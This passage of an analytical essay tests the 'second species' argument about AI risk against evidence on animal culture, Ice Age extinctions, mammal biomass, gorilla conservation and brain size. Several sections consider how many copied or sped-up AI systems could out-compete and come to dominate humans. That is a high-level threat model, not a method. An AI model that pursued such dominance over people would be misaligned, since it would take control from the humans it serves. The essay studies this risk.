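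The link between help and success among the children is only a correlation, and a child who spends longer at the box has more chances both to get help and to solve it alone. A later paper, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, added a control condition that the original lacked, in which children tried the box without social support. Some of them still reached the last stage, so a single child could find the solution, whereas cumulative culture is supposed to produce things that no individual could invent. The original experiment is good evidence that children share solutions far more readily than chimpanzees do, but weaker evidence that they need to share to reach those solutions.

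Victoria Horner, a primate researcher, raised a different criticism in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*. She wondered whether children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. She thought chimpanzees have the right elements for cumulative culture but take longer to invent a new behaviour and need to see it more often.

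Chimpanzees may also be too attached to methods that already work. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way of getting a food token out of a box, then let them watch another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those who saw a skilled chimpanzee did switch. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 167 American children aged three to five, most of whom switched to the better method once they had seen it. A species that drops a technique only when it stops working well will improve slowly, even if its members are good at copying.

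### Bees, chimpanzees and open-ended culture

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others a skill too difficult to invent alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 cast doubt on this.

In the first, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), researchers put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. About 75 balls lay nearby, but no chimpanzee managed this in three months, though each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the sequence, all after watching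 a skilled animal do it. Many others watched and never learned, including one that saw it done more than 400 times.

In the second, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab alone gave no reward. Two colonies had the box for 12 days and a third for 24, and no bee opened it. Training a demonstrator took about two days and required a temporary reward behind the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box after foraging alongside a demonstrator, without getting that extra reward.

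In both experiments, humans invented the skills, and neither study showed chimpanzees or bees adding a further step for the next generation to copy. So the experiments show that other animals can pass on a skill they couldn't invent. Human culture depends on this ability, but it also needs a regular supply of new skills worth passing on.

Morgan and Feldman's *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) compares human culture with animal cultures, with epigenetic inheritance (inherited changes in how genes work that leave the genes themselves unchanged), and with the effects of a parent's condition or behaviour on its offspring. It concludes that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain what is special about human culture. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports, for instance, that humpback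 whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. After considering seven alternatives, Morgan and Feldman settled on open-endedness. Animal cultures accumulate changes and then run up against limits, whereas human culture "never has to stop", as Morgan put it in a press release reprinted by SciTechDaily.

In The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the anthropologist Eli Elster gives the example of chimpanzees that crack nuts with rocks. They might gradually learn which rocks work best, but anyone holding a rock in the fist can swing it only so hard and so accurately. Tying the rock to a stick overcomes that limit. As far as anyone knows, chimpanzees don't have the idea of a handle, which can also improve cutting, throwing and painting.

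If this is right, intelligence still explains part of human dominance, even if culture explains much of it. Chimpanzees with perfect memories and excellent teachers might still never think of a handle. Morgan and Feldman end their paper with a hypothesis about what in human cognition makes culture open-ended, and Elster says that no one yet knows how human minds produce such breadth.

### The Tasmanian case

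One way to separate the two explanations is to find people who lost part of their culture but whose brains were as good as anyone else's. Tasmania looked like such a case. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the island off from mainland Australia, and over the following millennia its hunter-gatherers apparently lost valuable skills and technologies, as *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* recounts.

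Henrich explained the loss with a model of copying. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few get lucky or have a good idea and do better. In a large population there are enough of these exceptions to make up for the errors, and in a small one there may not be. The average level of skill changes from one generation to the next by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

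- Δz is the change in average skill.
- N is the number of people learning from one another.
- α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, so it is larger for harder skills.
- β measures how much learners' results vary.

Skill holds steady when Δz is zero, which happens when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). Maintaining the skill takes about 600 people if α is seven times β, and about 1,700 if it is eight times β. A moderately harder skill can therefore need a much larger population, and an isolated island might lose its most difficult techniques first.

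Archaeologists and philosophers disagree about whether this happened. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes a review of the archaeological record, which found that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich's model predicts the opposite. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* discusses other critics, who point to small populations that kept very complex technologies. They also point out that the effect of population size becomes much weaker when some of the model's assumptions are made more realistic. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that the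 effect also depends on how one defines complexity.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, looked at 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more tools and more complex tools. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes over several "generations". The planes came to fly further when each participant learned from one predecessor, but not when participants could learn from two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. People working alone improved about as much as those with one predecessor.

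Contact between groups may matter as much as their size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports a simulation in which thinly spread groups could keep complex techniques as long as they learned them from one another at least as fast as they lost them.

The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence for the cultural explanation. But it doesn't support the rival explanation either, since neither side thinks the Tasmanians' brains changed.

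### Culture needs brains that can sustain it

Evolution makes it harder to treat brains and culture as strictly opposed explanations. In Henrich's account, as the commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes it, people learned to process food, which allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains. Bigger brains could hold more culture, which in turn made them more useful. Orangutans may show a small-scale version of this. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from others. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested zoo animals of both species in similar conditions and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. One comparison between two species can't establish the cause, but the result fits the idea that a history of social learning also selects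 for individual intelligence.

The same difficulty affects the skills that the puzzle-box experiment singled out. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* observes that Dean and colleagues treat teaching, imitation and generosity as having made cumulative culture possible. The causation could partly run the other way, since being good at teaching and learning is an advantage once a group has techniques worth knowing.

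One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* claimed that a human raised without culture would behave no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. That may be too strong, but even if it is true, culture achieves little in a mind that can't absorb it. Kanzi, the symbol-using ape Bostrom mentions, lived among people but did not learn engineering.

The second species argument's premise about "superior cognitive abilities" is therefore defensible only if those abilities include learning from others, teaching them and working with them. Grace and Young's wording is better because it adds coordination. The argument's implications for AI then depend on how well AI systems can do these things.

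### A machine as clever as one person

If culture explains human power, intelligence alone would put a machine exactly as intelligent as one human roughly where Alice was. Grace thinks the same reasoning limits machines somewhat cleverer than any human. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good. In her view, anyone who expects a slightly superhuman machine to invent better weapons than a project of that size is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

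That figure overstates the thinking involved, because many of those hundred thousand people were building and operating plants. But a machine that did all the thinking would still need someone to build the plants.

Unlike Alice, language models start with a good deal of human culture, because they learn from a large part of what people have written. Another commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* pointed out that if someone had somehow had the computers and code to train a language model in 1950, it might not have been able to do much, because there was no internet to learn from. Grace stresses that she is guessing, but she expects AI systems to easily do better than humans at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating. She thinks this probably leaves them in an even better position to compete with humans than the simple comparison of intelligence suggests.

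Some of the inheritance is unwritten. People copy habits, learn by watching, and use objects that contain other people's knowledge. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from its designers' work even if nobody could explain all of it to the owner. AI systems could probably pick up this kind of knowledge too if people let them work in the right places, so part of their inheritance depends on what society allows.

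AI systems can also pass on skills by being copied, which no animal can do. Copying a trained model takes very little time, while training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years. Ngo told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that because AGIs would be so easy to copy, the obvious next step after building one is to have many. He also thinks people underrate cultural evolution in explaining humans, which is some reason to expect the interactions between many AGIs to matter.

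In terms of Henrich's model, copying an AI exactly eliminates both α, the shortfall that pulled skills down in small human populations, and β, the variation among learners. A million identical copies will preserve a skill perfectly, but if they all do the same thing, none of them will find a better way of doing it. To improve, they need different experiences or training, and some way to share what each has learned. Developers can provide both, but the ability to copy AI agents does not guarantee that groups of them will coordinate well in practice.

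*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* raises a related concern about where new ideas come from. It compares large models to earlier technologies, such as print, that transmit and organize what people know, and argues that imitation would be pointless without innovation. This is a good objection to a system that can only recombine what people have already written. The objection is weaker to the extent that AI systems make discoveries themselves. The cultural explanation of human dominance then starts to favour AI, because each discovery can reach every copy of a system.

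### A new threshold, or only more speed?

Even if AI systems become better at culture than humans, the comparison with apes may not hold. Humans may have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, with no comparable threshold beyond it. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argued that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and that since humans already do, AI could only do it faster. The essay's author was inclined to agree that the step from chimpanzees to humans is closer to a yes-or-no difference than the step from humans to AI, but acknowledged that this view might come from failing to see how much better AI could be at accumulating culture.

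Morgan and Feldman's hypothesis gives this some support, because if human culture has no ceiling, AI can't have a higher one. Vinding adds that humans would never be as baffled by AI as chimpanzees are by humans. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human science and politics at all, but humans have general concepts, such as those of physics and computation, that apply to any possible future intelligence.

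But understanding something in general terms may not help much in a contest with it. Someone who knows the rules of chess and how a chess program searches for moves will still lose to the program. And although an open-ended culture can keep making progress, some of its members may not reach a given discovery in time to use it.

No one can rule out a second threshold either. Another commenter noted that humans are the only known species to combine this much intelligence with such large-scale organization, so no one can tell from experience where a further threshold might be. One candidate is the ability to make copies of oneself that share goals and update one another's memories. Another is the ability to read and rewrite one's own code, although the essay's author was sceptical because even the people who build current systems can't read them in any useful sense.

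A large enough difference in speed might have the same effect as a threshold anyway. One participant in the discussion imagined being awake for only one day a month, which would make everyone else about thirty times faster, and expected to be overwhelmed by developments within a few of those days. In his interview with Filan, Ngo imagines making 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, and their computers, a thousand times faster, so that they would do 500 years of thinking in six months. Human history also has many cases in which one people conquered another with the same kind of brain, partly because it had accumulated more technology. So an advantage in accumulated culture can be dangerous even without a difference in kind.

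Ngo concedes that his scientists would find it much harder to engage with the outside world. Faster thinking helps most when thinking takes up most of the time, and Grace gives medicine as a field where it often doesn't. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however quickly anyone can analyse the results. In fields like that, a fast population of AI systems would spend most of its time waiting, unless it could run many trials at once or find a way to do without them.

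## What has human dominance meant for other species?

The second species argument also assumes that human dominance, whether it came from intelligence or culture, has been bad for other animals. This is mostly true for large animals, whose losses began long before farming.

### The Ice Age extinctions

Most of the world's largest land animal species died out over roughly the last 50,000 years. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Those lost included giant ground sloths, a giant marsupial and most kinds of elephant. The last sabre-toothed cats also died out. Very few species of plants, sea creatures or small animals went extinct. In *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, Lister (2011) therefore warns against comparing the event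 with the great mass extinctions, the worst of which destroyed an estimated 90% of species.

Svenning and colleagues describe large differences between regions:

| Region | When most of the losses came | How severe they were |
|---|---|---|
| Africa and southern Asia | spread over a long period | moderate |
| Northern Eurasia | 60,000–5,000 years ago, varying by area | more severe |
| North and South America | from 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago | very severe |
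| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 years ago | almost total |
| Madagascar | about 1,000 years ago | total or nearly so for the larger animals |
| New Zealand | about 600 years ago | total or nearly so for the larger animals |

The extinctions followed the spread of humans. Losses were mildest where humans and their ancestors had lived longest, perhaps because the animals there had time to adapt to being hunted. In places that no earlier human species had reached, all well-dated extinctions happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

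The main rival explanation is climate change, since the last ice age was ending during part of this period. Svenning and colleagues find little support for it. Earlier ice ages were as harsh and did not wipe out large animals in this way. Elephants and their relatives had survived many swings in climate during 18 million years in Europe before they vanished. In Australia, the spores of fungi that grow on dung, which researchers use to track large herbivores, declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable. Horses died out in North America but did well when people brought them back, so the continent could still support them.

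The evidence for climate as the cause is stronger in North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, estimated how many people and large animals lived there between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. They counted radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more hearths probably meant more people and more bones probably meant more animals. Because the dates are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on many possible timelines. Animal numbers fell as the climate cooled but showed no link with human numbers. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used the same data with a simpler method and found that hunting was the more likely cause in three cases and climate in five. Critics objected that no accurate measure of population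 exists for those years, but Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) repeated their conclusion in a published reply.

Even if their result is right, it concerns changes in human numbers, and a small population of hunters could kill too many mammoths without growing. A cold spell in North America also cannot explain losses in Australia at least 25,000 years earlier. Evidence from living animals also points to humans. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 surviving large species from their genomes. It finds that 91% of them declined, and that human expansion explains the timing better than climate does.

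Humans therefore explain the worldwide pattern better, though the causes on any one continent are still open to dispute. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026), for example, calls the evidence for South America inconclusive. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, points out that humans could have been decisive even if climate also mattered. Hunters were decisive if the animals would otherwise have survived the end of the last ice age, as most had survived the ends of earlier ones.

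### Small bands of hunters

Ice Age foragers are a useful test of the idea that collective agency makes a species dangerous in the short run. They had projectiles, traps and fire, but no farms, cities or engines. Cardini cites estimates that the world's human population may have been about half that of present-day London. One person with a spear posed little danger to a healthy mammoth, but a group could drive it into a trap.

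The hunters could drive a species to extinction without coordinating on anything larger than a hunt. Large animals breed slowly, so a few extra deaths each year can be enough to shrink a population. Suppose a mammoth herd would grow by 2% a year without hunting, but hunters kill 3%, so it shrinks by 1% a year. After 30 years about three-quarters of the animals are left, and an ageing hunter might notice only that hunting used to be easier. If the rates stay the same, about one animal in a thousand is left after 700 years. None of the hunters want the mammoths to die out, and their descendants would be better off if the mammoths survived.

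The extinctions were often slower than in the "blitzkrieg" version of the hunting theory, in which people swept across a continent and exterminated its large animals within centuries. Svenning and colleagues reject that version. In South America, the sites where people killed these animals span about 10,000 years. People may have lived alongside them for even longer, since *Anthropic cut marks in extinct megafauna bones from the Pampean region* (2024) describes a glyptodont, an armoured relative of the armadillo, that appears to have been butchered some 21,000 years ago. No kill sites have been found in Australia and New Guinea, where the losses were worst, but the record there is sparse.

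The foragers' case supports the short-run step, though the short run here is fairly long. It also shows that groups with modest collective agency can do enormous damage if there are many of them and they all want the same thing. Neanderthals and other earlier humans also hunted very large animals, but they didn't cause losses on this scale. Svenning and colleagues suggest that differences in population density and culture may explain why.

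### What the world's mammals weigh

Biomass, the total weight of all the animals in a group, gives a rough idea of how much of the world's food and space each group gets. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated it for all mammals:

| Group | Million tonnes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | about 630 | |
| Humans | about 390 | |
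| Wild marine mammals | about 40 | 20–80 |
| Wild land mammals | about 20 | 13–38 |

Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) converts these figures into shares of mammal biomass, with livestock and pets at 59%, humans at 36% and wild mammals at 5%. Dogs weigh about as much in total as all wild land mammals.

The figures for wild animals are uncertain because researchers have total population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and must estimate the rest with a model. One group of critics used local population densities instead and estimated that just 158 species weigh 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) replied in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method gives implausibly large populations and that ten species accounted for about 85% of the weight. Even if the critics' figure is added to the 40 million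 tonnes for marine mammals, wild mammals would make up less than a tenth of the total weight of all mammals.

Much of the decline is recent. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the biomass of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million. Most of that loss was at sea, largely because of industrial whaling. Countries banned commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, but the whales have only partly recovered.

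Land mammals weighed perhaps 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, and mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data. Humans and livestock therefore did more than take over the wild animals' share. People greatly enlarged the food supply with fertiliser, better crops and fossil fuels, but wild mammals, which had no influence over how people divided it, still declined.

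Biomass is a poor measure of how well animals live. Cattle make up 38% of all mammal biomass, more than any other mammal, including humans. But their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, and biomass doesn't show whether a cow grazes on a hillside or spends her life in a shed.

### How humans hunt

Humans kill some animals at much higher rates than other predators do. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compiles 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that predators kill in a year. Humans killed adult prey, which produce the next generation, at median rates up to 14 times higher than other predators did. *The human super predator revealed* (2015), published by Raincoast Conservation Foundation, some of the researchers' own organisation, reports that the figure of 14 is for fish. It also reports that humans killed large carnivores at 9 times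 the rate of other predators, but killed herbivores such as deer at about the same rate.

Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website on fisheries science, objects that the study compares humans with one predator species at a time. Suppose ten predator species each take 2% of the adult fish in a bay and fishing boats take 14%. The boats take seven times as much as any one of those species, but less than the 20% that the ten take together. The study therefore shows that humans are unusual for a single species, but not that they kill more of a given fish than all its other predators combined.

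Humans also prey on many more species than other predators do. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, found that people kill or capture 14,663 of 46,755 vertebrate species, or 31%. In comparisons with 19 other predators over the same areas, humans used about 5 to 300 times as many species. Counting live capture as predation makes the gap look larger, but for food alone humans still used about 4 to 122 times as many. Human use threatens 39% of the 14,663 species.

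Darimont and colleagues attribute this range to intelligence and cooperation, which produced technology and then worldwide trade. Nets, for example, catch fish more easily when they form shoals, which protect them from most other predators. Darimont and colleagues also cite a survey of about 800,000 kills by subsistence hunters, which recorded only 504 prey species. The two counts come from different kinds of data, so they are only roughly comparable. But subsistence hunters are as intelligent as anyone else, so most of the difference presumably comes from what large, connected societies can do.

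### Which harms need an intention?

Humans harm other species in at least four ways, and none of them requires anyone to wish the animals ill.

*Killing for use* is intentional, but the hunter or fisher usually has good reason to want the species to survive. However, if one person spares an animal, another may take it. Capture for the pet trade can even begin with affection, since someone who buys a wild-caught parrot probably likes parrots. Darimont and colleagues found that, of the land animal species people use, 74% go to the pet trade and 39% are eaten, with some counted under both.

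People can harm animals by *taking land* without having any attitude toward them. A farmer who clears forest for pasture wants grass, and may never learn which animals lived there. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* (2020) reports that livestock take up 26% of the world's land and that a third of all arable land is used to grow their feed. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* (2024) identifies changes in land use as a main cause of the worldwide decline in biodiversity.

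*Introducing other species* can do harm long after people have stopped paying attention. Thylacines (striped, dog-sized marsupial predators) and Tasmanian devils disappeared from mainland Australia around the time people introduced dingoes, though both survived in Tasmania. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. If dingoes did contribute, the people who brought them could hardly have foreseen it.

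*Confinement for farming* is different because it takes planning and almost complete control. Farmers decide where an animal lives, what it eats, whether it breeds and when it dies. This control is deliberate, but any suffering is usually a side effect of producing meat, milk or eggs cheaply. Confinement also makes a species more numerous. Poultry now weigh about 30 million tonnes in total, while estimates for all wild birds range from 5 to 24 million tonnes. A species can be safe from extinction even though its members have almost no control over their lives.

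People have done most of the recorded damage to other species while pursuing other goals, though they do sometimes set out to get rid of an animal, as when they poison rats.

### The gorillas

Russell named his problem after gorillas, which humans have both harmed and helped in recent history. There are two species, western and eastern, each with two subspecies. *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics of gorillas* (2024) gives about 360,000 western gorillas and possibly fewer than 10,000 eastern ones. Nearly all western gorillas are western lowland gorillas, and only a few hundred are Cross River gorillas. The eastern subspecies are Grauer's gorillas and mountain gorillas. *Ghost admixture in eastern gorillas* (2023) notes that all four subspecies are endangered or critically endangered.

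*A Genome-Wide Survey of Genetic Variation in Gorillas Using Reduced Representation Sequencing* (2013) lists the main threats to gorillas as habitat loss, hunting for meat and outbreaks of Ebola. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026), which adds that the spread of hunting with guns threatens primates in particular.

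Grauer's gorillas, which live in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, suffered from a human war. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (2016) estimates that their numbers fell by at least 77% in one generation, about 20 years, and links the decline to insecurity and to poaching by armed groups. It puts the whole eastern gorilla species at fewer than 5,000, half the upper limit in the 2024 paper. Gorillas breed too slowly to double in eight years, so the difference reflects the difficulty of counting them more than any recovery.

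Mountain gorillas have recovered. They live in two isolated areas, the Virunga volcanoes and Bwindi Impenetrable National Park in Uganda. The Virunga population rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016, and by 2018 the two areas together had just over 1,000. The International Union for Conservation of Nature then moved the subspecies from critically endangered to endangered. Rangers guard the gorillas and vets treat some of the injured, and tourists help pay for this work.

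Grauer's and mountain gorillas are close relatives, and nothing suggests that one is cleverer than the other, but people treated them differently. Human treatment has also mattered for other animals. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800% and its bison by more than 16,000%, and they credit greater public tolerance. These percentages are so high partly because so few animals were left. A herd of 50 that grew by 16,000% would number about 8,000.

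Russell's claim that gorillas have no future except the one humans allow is therefore close to the truth, though human control has limits. People did not choose the Ebola outbreaks and could not simply stop them. Mountain gorillas are safer than they were in 1980, but their protection lasts only as long as people keep paying for it, and they have no more power than they did then to make rangers protect them.

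### One dominant species

Humans show that one species can come to control what happens to most of the world's large animals without meaning to. But we can't tell from a single case which human traits were responsible, because human brains and culture evolved together. To separate their effects, we would want a species with human intelligence but no language, or one with fire but no culture, and neither exists.

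The case also doesn't show that a dominant species must be destructive. Cardini argues that human destructiveness "is not fate", since culture can change much faster than genes, and the abilities that let people damage ecosystems also let people restore them. Darimont and colleagues provide some evidence for this, describing how Indigenous peoples harvested Pacific herring sustainably for thousands of years before industrial fishing caused the stocks to collapse. But the Ice Age losses make it hard to blame modern society alone, and a species capable of restraint may not exercise it in time to prevent such losses.

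The record also gives little support to the idea that the harm humans do to a species depends on how much less intelligent it is. Elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet people helped wipe out most elephant species. Mice are much less intelligent and have done very well alongside people. Large bodies and slow breeding put elephants at risk despite their intelligence.

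## Do smarter animals generally dominate less smart ones?

If intelligence gave humans control over other species, smarter animals should also have at least some control over less smart ones. Grace argues that they don't, because species exist at every level of intelligence, yet elephants do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over the environment. She is probably wrong about the environment, since elephants push over trees and dig for water, which changes the land for many other animals. Elephants and gnats also compete for almost nothing, so the example is a weak test of whether smarter animals dominate less smart ones.

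Chimpanzees and leopards are a better pair to compare, because they live in the same places and leopards eat chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have not wiped out leopards and do not control the local ecosystem. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses this pair to argue that the human case is a sample of one. Its author, who claims no expertise, knew of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less smart ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

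A commenter on the essay offered an explanation from game theory, the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals want the same food. A hawk always fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. Suppose the food is worth 2 points and losing a fight takes away 10. Hawks do well while they are rare, but once they make up more than a fifth of the animals, they meet each other so often that doves do better. Both types therefore persist, and most contests end without a fight. Cleverness may not even help, since an animal that can only fight may beat a cleverer one that sees the danger and backs off. This explains why rivals often leave each other alive, but it doesn't apply well to leopards, which gain a meal by killing.

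### Measuring intelligence by brain size

No intelligence test works on hundreds of species, so biologists who want a larger sample usually compare brains. Bigger animals have bigger brains, so researchers use *relative brain size*, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size. They plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass, fit a line, and measure how far each species falls above or below it. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, found that mammal brain mass rises with roughly the two-thirds power of body mass, so a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy. If the smaller animal's brain weighs 10 grams, the larger animal's should weigh about 40 grams, and a 50-gram brain would be 25% larger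 than expected.

Relative brain size is a weak proxy for intelligence. Some researchers think cognitive ability depends more on the absolute size of the brain or the number of neurons in its cortex, as *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain* explains. Brains also process sights and sounds and control movement, so a species may have a large one because it has good hearing. The main reason to use relative brain size is that it correlates with more flexible behaviour in some groups, such as primates and bats.

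### Do bigger brains help animals settle in new places?

People have released animals outside their native ranges for centuries, often recording how many they released. Sol and colleagues used these records to test whether large brains help animals cope with unfamiliar food, predators and surroundings. They counted an introduction as a success if it produced a lasting population, and excluded introductions from the previous 20 years. Mammals succeeded in 343 of 446 attempts, or 77%.

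Species with relatively larger brains succeeded more often. The estimated effect was 1.45 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.64, and a result this strong would turn up about 3% of the time if brain size made no difference. Assuming natural logarithms, an animal with twice the expected brain size would have about 2.7 times the odds of success, which would raise a 77% chance to about 90%. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to nearly 7. The effect remained after Sol and colleagues controlled for how many animals people had released and how many kinds of habitat the species could use. But absolute brain mass had no effect, which weakens the evidence that intelligence helped if absolute size is the better guide to intelligence.

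The result for mammals matched an earlier one for birds, based on 645 introductions of 195 species. *Smart Moves* reports the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles, except in Australasia, where smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food was scarce and brains use a lot of energy. Other studies found no such link. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes a study of 39 introduced fish species in which success depended on fertility and parental investment. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that brain size determines which parrots establish themselves in the United States, though it describes its model as cursory. Parrots that arrived earlier were more likely to be breeding.

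Even the positive results show only that intelligence helps animals survive somewhere new. A deer population that persists for a century in a foreign forest counts as a complete success, whether or not it affects the other animals there. Intelligence is also only one way to survive. Larger-brained birds are more common in places with harsh and unpredictable seasons, but *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that some birds with relatively small brains, such as grouse, live in these places year-round.

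### Do bigger brains protect mammals from extinction?

Among living mammals, species with larger brains relative to their body size tend to be more endangered. *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) compared brain size with the International Union for Conservation of Nature's threat ratings. According to Business Recorder, Abelson measured the skulls and bodies of land mammals from small rodents to buffalo, and also examined a second set of more than 600 species worldwide. The correlation was strongest in small species. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying there is "no cognitive solution" for mammals whose forest is being bulldozed.

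The correlation might have little to do with how animals think, because large-brained mammals also breed slowly. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, tried to separate the two in 474 species. They compared 36 diagrams of which traits might affect which others, while allowing for the fact that related species resemble each other. In the diagrams that fitted best, larger brains went with longer pregnancies and later weaning, which in turn went with greater danger. They then estimated how each trait was related to the threat rating when the others were held constant:

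| Trait | Estimated effect on threat rating | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher population density | −0.57 | −0.92 to −0.28 |
| Longer gestation | 0.49 | 0.08 to 1.05 |
| Later weaning | 0.51 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| Larger brain | 0.41 | −1.07 to 2.11 |
| Larger body | −0.23 | −1.51 to 1.14 |

The interval for brain size includes zero, so there was no clear direct effect, but the interval is wide enough to allow a sizeable effect in either direction. Among primates, however, larger brains were associated with greater danger even after Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues accounted for breeding and population density.

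If large brains cause slow breeding, they indirectly cause the extra danger that comes with it. Some evidence suggests that they do slow breeding. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its energy, and guppies bred for larger brains had 19% fewer offspring. But if slow breeding evolved first and gave some species time to grow large brains, the brains may add no danger of their own. Large brains may also limit population density. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* compares two primates that weigh about 11 kg each. The Barbary macaque has a 95-gram brain and lives at 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang, a gibbon, has a 123-gram brain and lives at only 14.

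The link between brain size and extinction risk varies between groups of animals. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation* found that threatened marsupials have larger brains than others among large-bodied species, but smaller brains among small-bodied ones. Abelson had found that the link between larger brains and greater risk was strongest in small-bodied species. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite research in which large brains did not put birds at greater risk, perhaps because some birds share the work of raising their young.

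Larger brains seem to have been more useful in the past. UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* reports a later study by Abelson of 224 carnivore species over 40 million years. Doubling brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction for most species, but made little difference for the largest tenth. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that larger-brained mammals also survived the Ice Age extinctions better than smaller-brained ones of similar body size. Intelligence may have been a modest advantage for mammals until humans began to change their habitats faster than they could breed.

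### A fungus that kills frogs

Some of the worst damage by one species to others has involved no intelligence. The chytrid fungus infects the skin of amphibians, through which they absorb water and salts, and can eventually stop the animal's heart. In 2019, Ben Scheele and colleagues reported in *Science* that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species over half a century. Of these, 90 were presumed extinct and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Max Lambert and colleagues objected a year later that they could not reproduce these totals from the published data, and that the evidence for many species was thin. Scheele and colleagues stood by their conclusion, and both groups agreed that the fungus had done serious harm.

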